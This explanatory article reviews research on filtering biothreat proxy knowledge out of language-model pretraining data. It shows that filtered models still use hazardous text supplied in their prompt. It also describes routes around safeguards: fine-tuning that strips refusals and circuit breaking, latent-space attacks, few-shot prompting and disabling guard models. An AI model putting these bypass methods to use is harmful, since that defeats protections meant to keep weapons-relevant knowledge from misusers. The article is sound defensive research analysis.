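# Filtering Pretraining Data Does Not Stop a Model from Using Hazardous Knowledge Given in Its Prompt

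## What data filtering removes from a model

A language model trained on text without documents about biological threats can state very little about them, and long further training on the missing material only partly closes the gap with a model trained on unfiltered text. But the filtered model answers questions on the subject almost as well as the unfiltered one when its prompt contains a passage with the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) reports both results for a family of models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained from scratch with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

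Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a chosen topic from the training text so that the model never learns from them. Developers have a practical reason to filter this early, because knowledge is hard to remove from a model once learned, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out.

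Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. In-context knowledge is information the model reads in its prompt, whether a user typed it or a search tool fetched it. A closed-book test measures parametric knowledge by giving the model only the question. An open-book test also provides a passage that contains the answer. Filtering pretraining data changes the weights the model learns, so its effect shows up in closed-book scores.

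### Why open-weight models need safeguards in the weights

A company that keeps its weights private can screen requests and answers, watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. None of this works for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run without monitoring. Users can switch off a filter that ships with the model. They can also remove the refusals its developer trained in by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on text they choose. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but it cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

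A safeguard for an open-weight model has to be in the weights and survive changes to them. Its tamper resistance is the amount of modification it withstands. Refusal training has low tamper resistance because it leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a little fine-tuning gets the model to use it again. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the study, argues for filtering because a model that is ignorant of the subject is of little use to an attacker even if all its refusals have failed.

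### The filter, step by step

The team filtered out biothreat proxy knowledge rather than genuinely dangerous material. Proxy knowledge is fairly harmless biology that correlates with hazardous knowledge and stands in for it in experiments. The team defined and measured it using WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark that comes with 24,453 scientific papers containing proxy knowledge and another 66,360 on general biology.

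The filter starts with a blocklist. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then judged whether each term on its own was related to biological risk. The team then kept only the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in proxy papers. A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training set without further review, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did. This string search needs no AI model and takes almost no compute.

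Documents with two or more terms go to a classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model ModernBERT-Large, which estimates the probability that a text contains proxy knowledge. Its 198,184 training examples include papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, since relevant knowledge on the web often looks nothing like a journal paper. The classifier processes long documents in chunks and rejects the whole document if the estimated probability for any chunk exceeds only 0.0105, or about 1%. Even in its most compute-intensive configuration, the filtering added only 0.83% to the computation that training required.

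O'Brien and colleagues combined these parts in two main ways, which differ in how they treat annealing. Annealing is the last stretch of pretraining, in which developers reset the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and switch to a smaller amount of better and more specialised text. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, then annealed on 50 billion tokens. Half of the annealing text was more web pages, and most of the rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia and example instructions with answers.

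- The strong filter uses the blocklist alone throughout and discards every document with two or more terms. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents.
- The weak filter treats pretraining identically but adds the classifier in the annealing stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

The difference matters in annealing because the scientific text is concentrated there, and a list of technical terms cannot separate relevant papers from papers on neighbouring topics. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the proxy material, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was proxy material, depending on the test set. The classifier also makes mistakes. The weak filter removed a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting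 software from reverse engineering. The team accepted such losses to miss as little proxy material as possible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines removing individual tokens instead of whole documents.

### The models and their unfiltered twin

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The baseline received the full text. The filtered models share its architecture and training settings, and they repeated a little of their remaining text to reach the same total. The study's great strength is that a difference in scores between the baseline and a filtered model can be attributed to the data. Commercial developers mention filtering in passing, but they don't publish what they removed or how the model would have turned out without filtering.

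The models also have limited abilities. They had no chat training, and according to the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, they do not follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so structured tests suit them best. The team trained them only until the baseline passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test. It reached 52.79%, compared with 72.43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size. Filtering may be less effective on stronger models, and Casper and colleagues list as unresolved whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering.

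### What the filtered models no longer know

The original WMDP-Bio overstates what a model knows. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. To find questions that can be answered through shortcuts, the team showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. Each model scored above 50%. The team dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, leaving 868 in a "robust" multiple-choice set. The baseline model had scored 73.33% on the dropped questions and only about 43% on the rest, so shortcuts had raised its original score considerably.

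A second version, called cloze, never shows the model the four answers side by side. The evaluators calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, correct for the answer's length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. Questions that depend on comparing options, such as those with "all of the above", do not work in this format, and removing them leaves 1,076.

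O'Brien and colleagues report these closed-book scores, along with results on tests of general ability:

| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |

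On cloze questions, the model trained with the strong filter does no better than guessing. On multiple choice, both filtered models stay nine or ten points above chance, so EleutherAI's summary that filtering brought scores close to random fits the cloze results much better than the multiple-choice results. The weak filter removed half of the baseline's lead over the 25% chance score on multiple choice and more than four fifths of it on cloze. Some of the remaining lead may be test-taking skill, which a biology filter would not remove.

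To test whether the filtered models had just had less practice with exam questions, the team trained the baseline and the weak-filter model on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents, first filtered with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so missing knowledge of the subject explains the gap better than lack of practice.

Filtering barely changed the model's general ability. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the strong filter lowered the score by less than two points and the weak filter lowered it by a tenth of a point. Scores for physical common sense and for choosing plausible continuations of everyday scenes shifted by less than one point. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and doesn't show that filtering makes models more capable. The baseline's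 own LAMBADA score dropped from 63% to 47% during annealing, which suggests that the test is sensitive to the mix of text in that stage.

Anthropic published a second case in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on harmful-knowledge questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to chance, with no significant drop on harmless tests. The effect is smaller than EleutherAI's but in the same direction, with a different filter and different models.

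Other attempts have gone less well. OpenAI wrote in its model card for gpt-oss that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Yet Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and others that found an implementation of filtering ineffective on that model. They add that model cards rarely give enough detail to explain such differences. Developers are still filtering data, and in new fields. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from the training material, and the model's score on the company's own test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to InternetUA's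 *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which leaves most of the ability in place.

What a filter targets seems to matter as much as how well it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering can remove a scientific fact because the fact is precise and appears in few documents. They suggest that toxic language and a willingness to go along with harmful requests are harder to filter out because they need no precise knowledge and a model can learn them from almost anywhere in its training data. They also tested smaller models that another group had trained. The version trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart and was easier to mislead with examples in the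 prompt.

The loss of biology knowledge was also durable. The team fine-tuned its models on the WMDP-Bio proxy papers, the most relevant text available, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the baseline. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining, failed early in the same attack. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge. The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run it could run a longer one. They hope that attackers will struggle to obtain good data, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Later work has made the result look less secure. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also finds filtering substantially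 more durable than removing knowledge after training, but its one-billion-parameter model, trained with medical text filtered out, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as its unfiltered counterpart. Predicting text is a looser standard than answering exam questions, so the two results can both hold. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and disputes that the missing information caused the slow recovery of EleutherAI's models.

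## How the open-book test exposed the limit

Fine-tuning restores missing knowledge by changing the weights, which requires training data, hardware and some skill. Pasting a document into the prompt requires none of these. Software can also automate it through retrieval augmentation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web search, often work this way. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested whether their filtered models could use biothreat proxy knowledge they had not learned in training when it was supplied in the prompt.

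### How the team built the test

The team took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP-Bio proxy papers, which it had also used to build the filter, so the abstracts are typical of the text that the filter removes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a four-option question about each abstract. The models answered each question both with the abstract in the prompt (open-book) and without it (closed-book).

O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions with a single correct answer that experts would know without the abstract, so that a model could in principle answer from its weights. Nonexperts had to find the questions trivial with the abstract but hard without it, so that general knowledge would not be enough.

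The team's instructions to Claude also guarded against some shortcuts. The team told Claude not to mention the paper, so that each question would make sense by itself. It chose the letter of each correct answer in advance to keep Claude from favouring one position. It also told Claude to try not to make the correct answer the longest, which was a giveaway in the original WMDP-Bio.

An invented plant shows how the two versions differ. Suppose a botany filter has removed everything about the sorrel lantern, a flower that does not exist, and the test supplies this passage:

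> The sorrel lantern grows on sea cliffs. Its petals close in the evening, once enough salt from the air has settled on them. Flowers that researchers rinsed with fresh water each afternoon stayed open all night.

The question is why the petals close, and the options are that the air cools, the light fades, salt builds up or moths stop visiting. Someone who has never heard of the flower can only guess without the passage, and might well choose fading light because many real flowers close at dusk. But anyone who can read the passage will choose salt. A model can also answer correctly without knowing any botany if it can match the question to a sentence in the passage.

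### What the models scored

The filtered models scored close to random chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. In their article for a general audience, O'Brien and colleagues call the open-book result "near-baseline performance."

The paper shows the scores only as bars in a chart, so the descriptions here are approximate. The closed-book scores may be further above chance than "close to chance" suggests, as they were on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio. On 1,000 questions with four options, guessing produces a score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of cases, so a score in the low thirties would be a sign of some remaining knowledge or test-taking skill.

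Other researchers cannot simply rerun the test, because the 1,000 questions are not in the collection of models and datasets that O'Brien and colleagues released. But they could build a similar one, because the models are public, the paper's appendix contains the instructions to Claude, and researchers can apply for access to the WMDP papers.

### What the two gaps measure

The models differ only in their training data, so the gap between their closed-book scores measures what filtering removed. The open-book gap measures how much protection remains once someone supplies the text. The filtered models nearly caught up when given the abstract, so filtering did little to stop them from using supplied text. Without the closed-book scores, a high open-book score could also mean that the filter had failed and the models already knew the answers.

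O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because models perform best when they combine knowledge in the weights with knowledge in the prompt. The unfiltered model may sometimes recall an answer that it fails to find in the abstract. Some of the abstracts may even have been in its training data, since almost a quarter of its annealing data was academic papers. Knowledge in its weights may also help it interpret the abstract, since a dense sentence is easier to process when the technical terms appeared often in training.

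A simple calculation shows how much memory alone could explain. Suppose that both models find the answer in the abstract with probability *r*, and that when they fail they do as well as they would have done closed-book. If *C* is a model's closed-book score, its open-book score *O* is

*O* = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *C*

The open-book gap is then (1 − *r*) times the closed-book gap. For the weak filter, the closed-book gap on the robust WMDP-Bio questions was nine points. If both models found the answer 80% of the time, the filtered model would trail by 1.8 points open-book, even though it read just as well as the unfiltered one. So a small open-book gap is not evidence that filtering damaged the model's ability to read about biology.

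A gap that small would also be hard to tell apart from noise. With scores close to 90%, as in this example, two equally good models could easily differ by two or three points on a 1,000-question test. Researchers could separate memory from reading by writing passages about invented organisms in the same technical vocabulary. Neither model could remember the answers, so any consistent gap would have to come from reading.

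### How difficult the questions were

The paper describes the difficulty of the questions in two ways that are hard to reconcile. According to the main text, nonexperts should find them trivial once they have the abstract. But in the instructions reproduced in the appendix, the team told Claude that the questions were for a PhD-level open-book test. The abstract had to contain the answer, but finding it was supposed to take "a deep understanding" and "solid background knowledge".

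The sorrel lantern question above is trivial in the main text's sense, because the passage states the answer. A harder question would be which treatment keeps the petals open overnight: a lamp, a heater, a net against moths or a spray of distilled water. The passage supports the last option without stating it, so the reader has to work out that rinsing helps by removing salt and know that distilled water contains none.

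How worrying the result is depends on whether the questions required understanding the text or only looking up a stated fact. If most only required looking up a fact, the test shows that filtering does not stop a model from finding a sentence and repeating it. That is a real but modest limit, because a person with the abstract could often find the sentence too. If the questions required understanding, the filtered models can reason about specialist text despite having seen almost none in training. That would help an unskilled user much more, because they could give the model papers they cannot follow themselves.

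The scores suggest that most of the questions were easy. The unfiltered model gets only 45% on MMLU, which includes high-school and college subjects, so it would be unlikely to do well on questions that needed a PhD student's understanding. The general-audience article also says that in the open-book setting the model "simply needs to read the context". This evidence is indirect, and O'Brien and colleagues do not report testing the questions' difficulty on people. They could have sorted the questions by whether the abstract states the answer outright and compared the gap between the models in each group. If the filtered models fell behind only on questions that required some background knowledge, filtering would offer more protection than the overall result suggests.

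Having a model write the questions may also have made the open-book version easier. A writer working from an abstract tends to reuse its wording, so the correct option may share more words with the abstract than the wrong ones do. A model could choose correctly by matching words, without using the question. Showing a model the abstract and the options without the question would test for this, much as the team's shortcut check did on WMDP-Bio, but O'Brien and colleagues do not describe such a test. Mistakes in Claude's answer key are a smaller concern because they would tend to lower every model's score.

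### What the test leaves unmeasured

Each open-book prompt contains one abstract, always the right one. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to retrieval augmentation with perfect retrieval, free of noisy, misleading or conflicting information. In practice, someone has to think of a useful search first, and the results may be irrelevant, outdated or wrong. A filtered model has less knowledge to help it discount a bad document, so the gap between it and an unfiltered model could be wider with real search results than it was in the test.

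However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtered models are only marginally worse than unfiltered ones at recognising text from the removed subject, and that the difference shrinks as models get larger. A filtered model could therefore probably pick out which search results are on topic. Telling a sound paper from a flawed one is harder, and neither study shows whether a filtered model could do it.

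The test also supplied little text. An abstract summarises a paper's findings and leaves out most of the method. The team trained its models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so many full papers would not have fitted in the prompt, let alone several at once. The test therefore does not show whether a filtered model could combine facts from many documents or notice that two of them disagree.

The format was equally undemanding, because choosing one of four answers is easier than producing a correct explanation, which these models could hardly have attempted without chat training. Larger models with that training would probably find the answer in a passage more often, which by the calculation above would shrink the open-book gap. But a larger unfiltered model would also know more to begin with, which would widen the closed-book gap, so the net effect is hard to predict. O'Brien and colleagues call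 for research on larger and more capable filtered models to learn how filtering works at different scales.

Planning and practical laboratory help are even further from what the test covers. Someone carrying out a long project has to decide what to do next, recognise when a step has failed and work out why. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, and that dangerous capability may also depend on interpreting images and using tools as an agent. The open-book test has the same limitation. A high score does not show whether a filtered model with a library of papers could guide a novice through laboratory work.

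Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher, has since come to see this kind of help as more important. The 2025 paper argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool would probably add little, because a person could use the same tool directly. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), O'Brien called this a failure of foresight that relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien already knows how to code, yet reports a "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate experiments around the clock. This is one person's experience in software, where an agent can do the work itself, whereas laboratory biology still needs a person to carry out the experiments. But it suggests that a model can greatly help someone who could have looked everything up, and a test of single questions about single abstracts cannot detect that.

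## Why missing knowledge can be supplied again, and how much that matters

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted the open-book result in *UnUnlearning* (2024), the year before O'Brien and colleagues published it. They were writing about unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model after training. They objected that a user can put the knowledge back through the prompt, and called this "ununlearning". Their definition includes knowledge that a model never learned, so it also applies to pretraining data filtering. The paper presents an argument but no experiments. Filtering removes particular facts, but the model can still read and reason, and it keeps most of what it knows about neighbouring subjects.

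### The tiger and the zebra

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the argument with a toy world that has six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, large size, stripes and galloping. The features combine into animals:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers, and removes the concept perfectly. The model still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean, because it needs those last two to recognise a zebra. A user who writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat restores the whole concept in one sentence. The developer could also remove the concept of stripes, but then the model would fail to recognise zebras.

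In general form, the claim is

*M*(*X*) ≈ *M′*(prompt + *X*)

Here *M* is the original model, *M′* is the model without the forbidden knowledge, *X* is the forbidden material, including questions about it, "prompt" is the context that the user adds, and ≈ means that the outputs are about the same. With the right context, *M′* answers about as *M* would without it. The test in *Deep Ignorance* was stricter because the unfiltered model was given the abstract too, and the filtered models still did almost as well.

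The relation holds if a suitable prompt exists, no matter how long it is or how much its writer has to know. One sentence is enough for the tiger because the model already has all the parts. A working knowledge of a scientific field might take many books, and a person who could pick the right ones would already know a good deal about the field. This limit on filtering is therefore most serious for knowledge that fits in a short, easily found text.

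### Why better removal would not help

The strictest standard for unlearning requires a model to be indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. A model that was never trained on the data meets this standard automatically, so Shumailov and colleagues treat it as the best case for any removal method. If users can supply the missing knowledge to that model in the prompt, they can do the same with a model from which it was removed less completely.

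EleutherAI's filtered models are close to this best case, apart from any documents the filter missed. A more accurate filter would lower their closed-book scores but barely change their open-book scores. In the earlier worked example, raising the closed-book gap from 9 to 18 points would raise the open-book gap only from 1.8 to 3.6 points.

This reasoning applies to methods that aim to make a model ignorant. Developers can also train a model to fail whenever a subject comes up, which makes it perform worse on that subject than a model that never learned about it. Circuit breaking does this, as does gradient ascent, which trains a model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a test on Yi-6B, a model with six billion parameters, in which gradient ascent cut a score of 78.9 to zero. Putting five examples of the forgotten material in the prompt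 raised the score only to 0.01. The examples did not necessarily contain the answers, so this was a weaker test of the method than an open-book one. But it shows that a prompt can affect a model with suppressed knowledge differently from a model that lacks the knowledge.

### Stating a fact and supplying its parts

A user can supply a missing fact directly, or supply other facts from which the model can infer it. The two sorrel lantern questions illustrate these cases. The passage states why the petals close, but a model has to infer that distilled water would keep them open.

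Hazardous facts that a model infers from its prompt are harder to guard against than those the prompt states. A monitoring system could recognise a stated fact, but each of the premises used to infer it might look harmless. Shumailov and colleagues point out that developers often cannot foresee what a model could infer from a set of harmless facts.

A model seems to need relevant information in its prompt, not just examples or terms from the subject. O'Brien and colleagues also put 16 biology questions and their answers in the prompt, without a passage about the question being asked, and the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, reports a similar weakness in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters trained on text without medical content. When asked common health questions, the models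 repeated medical terms from the question but almost always misused them, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Related knowledge can nevertheless make up for a surprising amount of what is missing. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check, so the models had never seen the rule applied that a player in check must deal with the threat at once. The researchers then tested them on positions with a check. The models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

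Training on positions without a check taught the models most of what makes a good reply, but they were less reliable at telling which replies were legal. Marosi and Antal tested this with pairs of positions and the same two moves, one legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. The largest model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained on ordinary games.

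In a related experiment, a model read chess games containing checks but was not trained to predict the replies. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. When Marosi and Antal restored that training, a very small amount was enough to shift much of this probability to other moves, while the ranking of the legal replies stayed the same. The model had mainly been missing one rule. A language model might be able to get such a rule from a sentence in its prompt, but this is a guess, because the experiment restored training data and did not use prompts.

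Models do not learn every skill so easily from related ones. The same researchers trained a model on a text notation for molecules, in which a digit marks the point where a ring closes, but withheld training on that digit. The model gave the correct digit a probability of only 0.0004.

### Removing the neighbouring knowledge too

If neighbouring knowledge helps a model fill gaps, a broader filter might make the model less able to use hazardous knowledge given in its prompt. The chess experiments support the claim that neighbouring knowledge helps fill gaps. Marosi and Antal estimated how much the rest of the training data contributed to handling checks. This contribution fell by 63% when they withheld training on related positions, where a careless move would expose the king, and by 19% or 33% when they withheld training on randomly chosen groups of positions.

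How much useful knowledge filtering removes depends on how closely the unwanted subject is tied to useful ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters on models trained on English Wikipedia. The narrow filter removed biology articles, and the broad one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The broad filter left the model with less biology knowledge but did disproportionate damage to its knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. It was also only slightly harder to undo by fine-tuning, which took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for the narrow filter.

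Filtering out one subject can also harm a model's knowledge of related subjects. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of their training text and measured how much less probable their largest model then rated the correct answers to test questions. The penalty was 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general ones. The biology penalty was about a third of the medical one, although they wanted to keep biology knowledge.

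Protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of prose, are a more favourable case for filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) compared filters that removed narrower and wider sets of viral proteins. In a 650-million-parameter model, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest and did 1.6 times as much damage to predictions about viral proteins. Predictions about other proteins hardly changed. Subjects in ordinary text share far more vocabulary and background. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) warn that no method may be able to separate heavily overlapping abilities cleanly.

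None of these studies measured whether a broader filter makes supplied text less useful. It probably would when the model has to combine a passage with background knowledge, but it is unlikely to help much when the passage states the answer. Models learn to read from all of their training text, so removing more topics would not remove that ability. Broader filtering would also make the model less useful for legitimate work in biology and medicine.

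### Whether the user needs the model

O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that people could use the search tool themselves. This is still a serious practical objection, and it is strongest for questions like those in the open-book test, where a person who has the abstract usually has the answer.

The objection also implies that the limit matters mostly for texts that people can obtain but cannot use by themselves, which for a layperson includes most specialist research. A user cannot paste in a text that is secret or that nobody has written, so filtering is still useful in those cases. If a text is public and easy to follow, the user gains little from the model.

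A model could add a great deal to such texts by defining terms, restating dense paragraphs in plain words, answering follow-up questions and connecting findings from different papers. The footnote doesn't account for the difference between having a document and understanding it. O'Brien's later experience with coding agents suggests the same.

Filtering may still reduce the help a model gives, even to a user who has the relevant documents. Understanding a research paper takes background knowledge, and the filter removes much of that along with the papers, so the model teaches the subject poorly. The user could also supply a textbook, but would have to know which one, and the model would have to make sense of a much longer text.

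The open-book test does not show how much help a filtered model can still give, because it involves no human user and does not require combining documents. A better test would give novices harmless documents on an unfamiliar subject and ask them to complete a task with no model, a filtered model or an unfiltered one. Any improvement from no model to the filtered model would measure the help that filtering failed to prevent, and any further improvement with the unfiltered model would measure the help that it did prevent. Until someone runs such a test, neither the footnote's claim of limited benefit nor the reply to it is supported by measurements.

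This limit of filtering can be an advantage for a company that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. Those users could then use the knowledge without it being in the model's weights.

### What later studies have tested

There appears to be no direct replication of the open-book result. Later studies of filtering mostly accept it and test something else.

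Shilov and colleagues developed a method that steers knowledge of a chosen subject into a small set of weights during training, then deletes those weights. They expect the resulting model to be as vulnerable to text supplied in a prompt as a filtered one, but did not test this. Their largest model had 254 million parameters, too small for meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. Roland and colleagues built removable modules that serve a similar purpose. Both they and Glarou and Jaggi tested whether fine-tuning restored the missing abilities, but not whether prompts did. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that supplied sequences could weaken filtering in protein models that retrieve related proteins before making a prediction, but their own models do not do this.

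Studies that put removed material in the prompt have used unlearned models. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) varies the amount of biology or cybersecurity text and the number of worked examples in the prompt to test whether suppressed knowledge returns. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) examines whether unlearning affects a model's ability to use forgotten knowledge when the prompt contains it, a question it calls largely overlooked. Because unlearning can suppress knowledge without removing it, these results cannot replace a replication on models trained on filtered data.

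The most important untested question is what happens in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on data from their best filter predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. But they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a removed skill from a few documents that slipped through the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool placed in its prompt.

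Evidence from further training is mixed. Marosi and Antal kept a seven-billion-parameter model from training on the names of capital cities, then allowed it to do so at successive stages. In one run, the model needed 15%, then 11%, then 1.8% as much data to learn the capitals as a new model would, because its general progress had made them much easier to learn. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models also improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but had so much more to recover that they needed more data in total. Neither study shows how much a larger model could learn from a prompt, and nobody seems to have published an open-book test of a filtered model close to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

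Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if their warning proves right. A model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give a monitoring system more text to check for misuse. That would help a company that runs its own model but would not protect an open-weight model.

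## Which defenses cover the gap

A filtered model can use hazardous text in its prompt because it can still read and reason. Covering that gap takes a safeguard that either disrupts the model's processing of the forbidden subject or controls the contents of the prompt and the answer. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a safeguard of the first kind, by adding it to their filtered models. They call the combination defense in depth, which means using several safeguards with different weaknesses so that one can work where another fails.

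### How circuit breaking works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use to work out the next word. Circuit breaking is further training, after pretraining, that changes the activations for one subject and leaves the others alone. It needs a collection of harmless text and a collection of text on the forbidden subject, and it goes as follows:

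1. The original model processes a text, and the trainers record its activations *h* at chosen layers.
2. The model in training processes the same text and produces activations *h′*.
3. If the text is harmless, training penalises any difference between *h′* and *h*.
4. If the text is on the forbidden subject, training pushes *h′* until it is orthogonal to *h*, meaning at right angles to it: *h* · *h′* = 0.

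Orthogonal activations have no component in the original direction. The later layers learned to find information along that direction, so they cannot use these activations. The scrambling works on facts from either the weights or the prompt because it affects how the model processes the subject, not how it stores any particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues trained these changes into small add-on matrices, called low-rank adapters, at six of the model's layers.

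They also tried a variant with latent adversarial training. During training, an automated adversary takes four steps, each nudging the model's activations to make the unwanted output more likely, and the model then learns to withhold that output despite the nudges. This is meant to bring out abilities that ordinary training text would leave hidden, so that the model can be trained against those too. The two versions performed about equally overall, though the adversarial one tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

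### What circuit breaking adds to filtering

Filtering and circuit breaking performed similarly on closed-book questions. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, while filtering was slightly more effective on cloze questions. On the open-book test, filtering alone did not stop models from using the abstract in the prompt, but filtered models with either version of circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer.

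The models had no chat training, so they "resisted" by choosing wrong options rather than by refusing. A user of such a model could get a wrong or garbled answer without any warning. Circuit breaking lowered general test scores only slightly, but O'Brien and colleagues report no matching open-book test on ordinary biology, so it is unclear how much it would also disrupt a model's use of legitimate text in its prompt.

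Adding circuit breaking also made filtered models robust to few-shot prompting with example questions and answers, against which filtering alone gave only partial protection. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of latent-space attacks, in which someone who holds the weights alters the activations directly while the model runs. These attacks were surprisingly effective against filtered models on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than uncovering knowledge of biology. Filtering beat circuit breaking on average against adversarial prompts found by automated search.

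Another addition, training on false information, failed. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biothreat proxy papers with false information, subtly in one version and blatantly in another, and added these fake papers to the last stage of pretraining. The models then learned the real material slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, but their proxy scores often rose. The researchers think the fake papers familiarised the models with biology enough to help them exploit shortcuts in the tests.

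### The layer a user can remove

Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text rapidly disabled circuit breaking, though it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. An attacker therefore needs no biology data to remove circuit breaking, and a company that adapts the model to its own documents could remove it without noticing.

Circuit breaking's fragility is to be expected, because the method leaves knowledge in the model and interferes with its use. If circuit breaking were removed from a filtered model, the model should still lack the filtered knowledge, so it would keep its closed-book protection but lose its protection against hazardous text supplied in the prompt. No tested combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

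Users of an open-weight model can remove the layer of defense that covers text supplied in the prompt. Guard models, which screen prompts and answers, have the same weakness. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that anyone with the weights can trivially disable them. The framework, from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, rates data filtering among the most durable defenses available but acknowledges that it does not stop a model from using dangerous information fed to it. It asks developers for defense in depth, which includes guard models because they prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users.

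That kind of deterrence is limited, though, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else to download.

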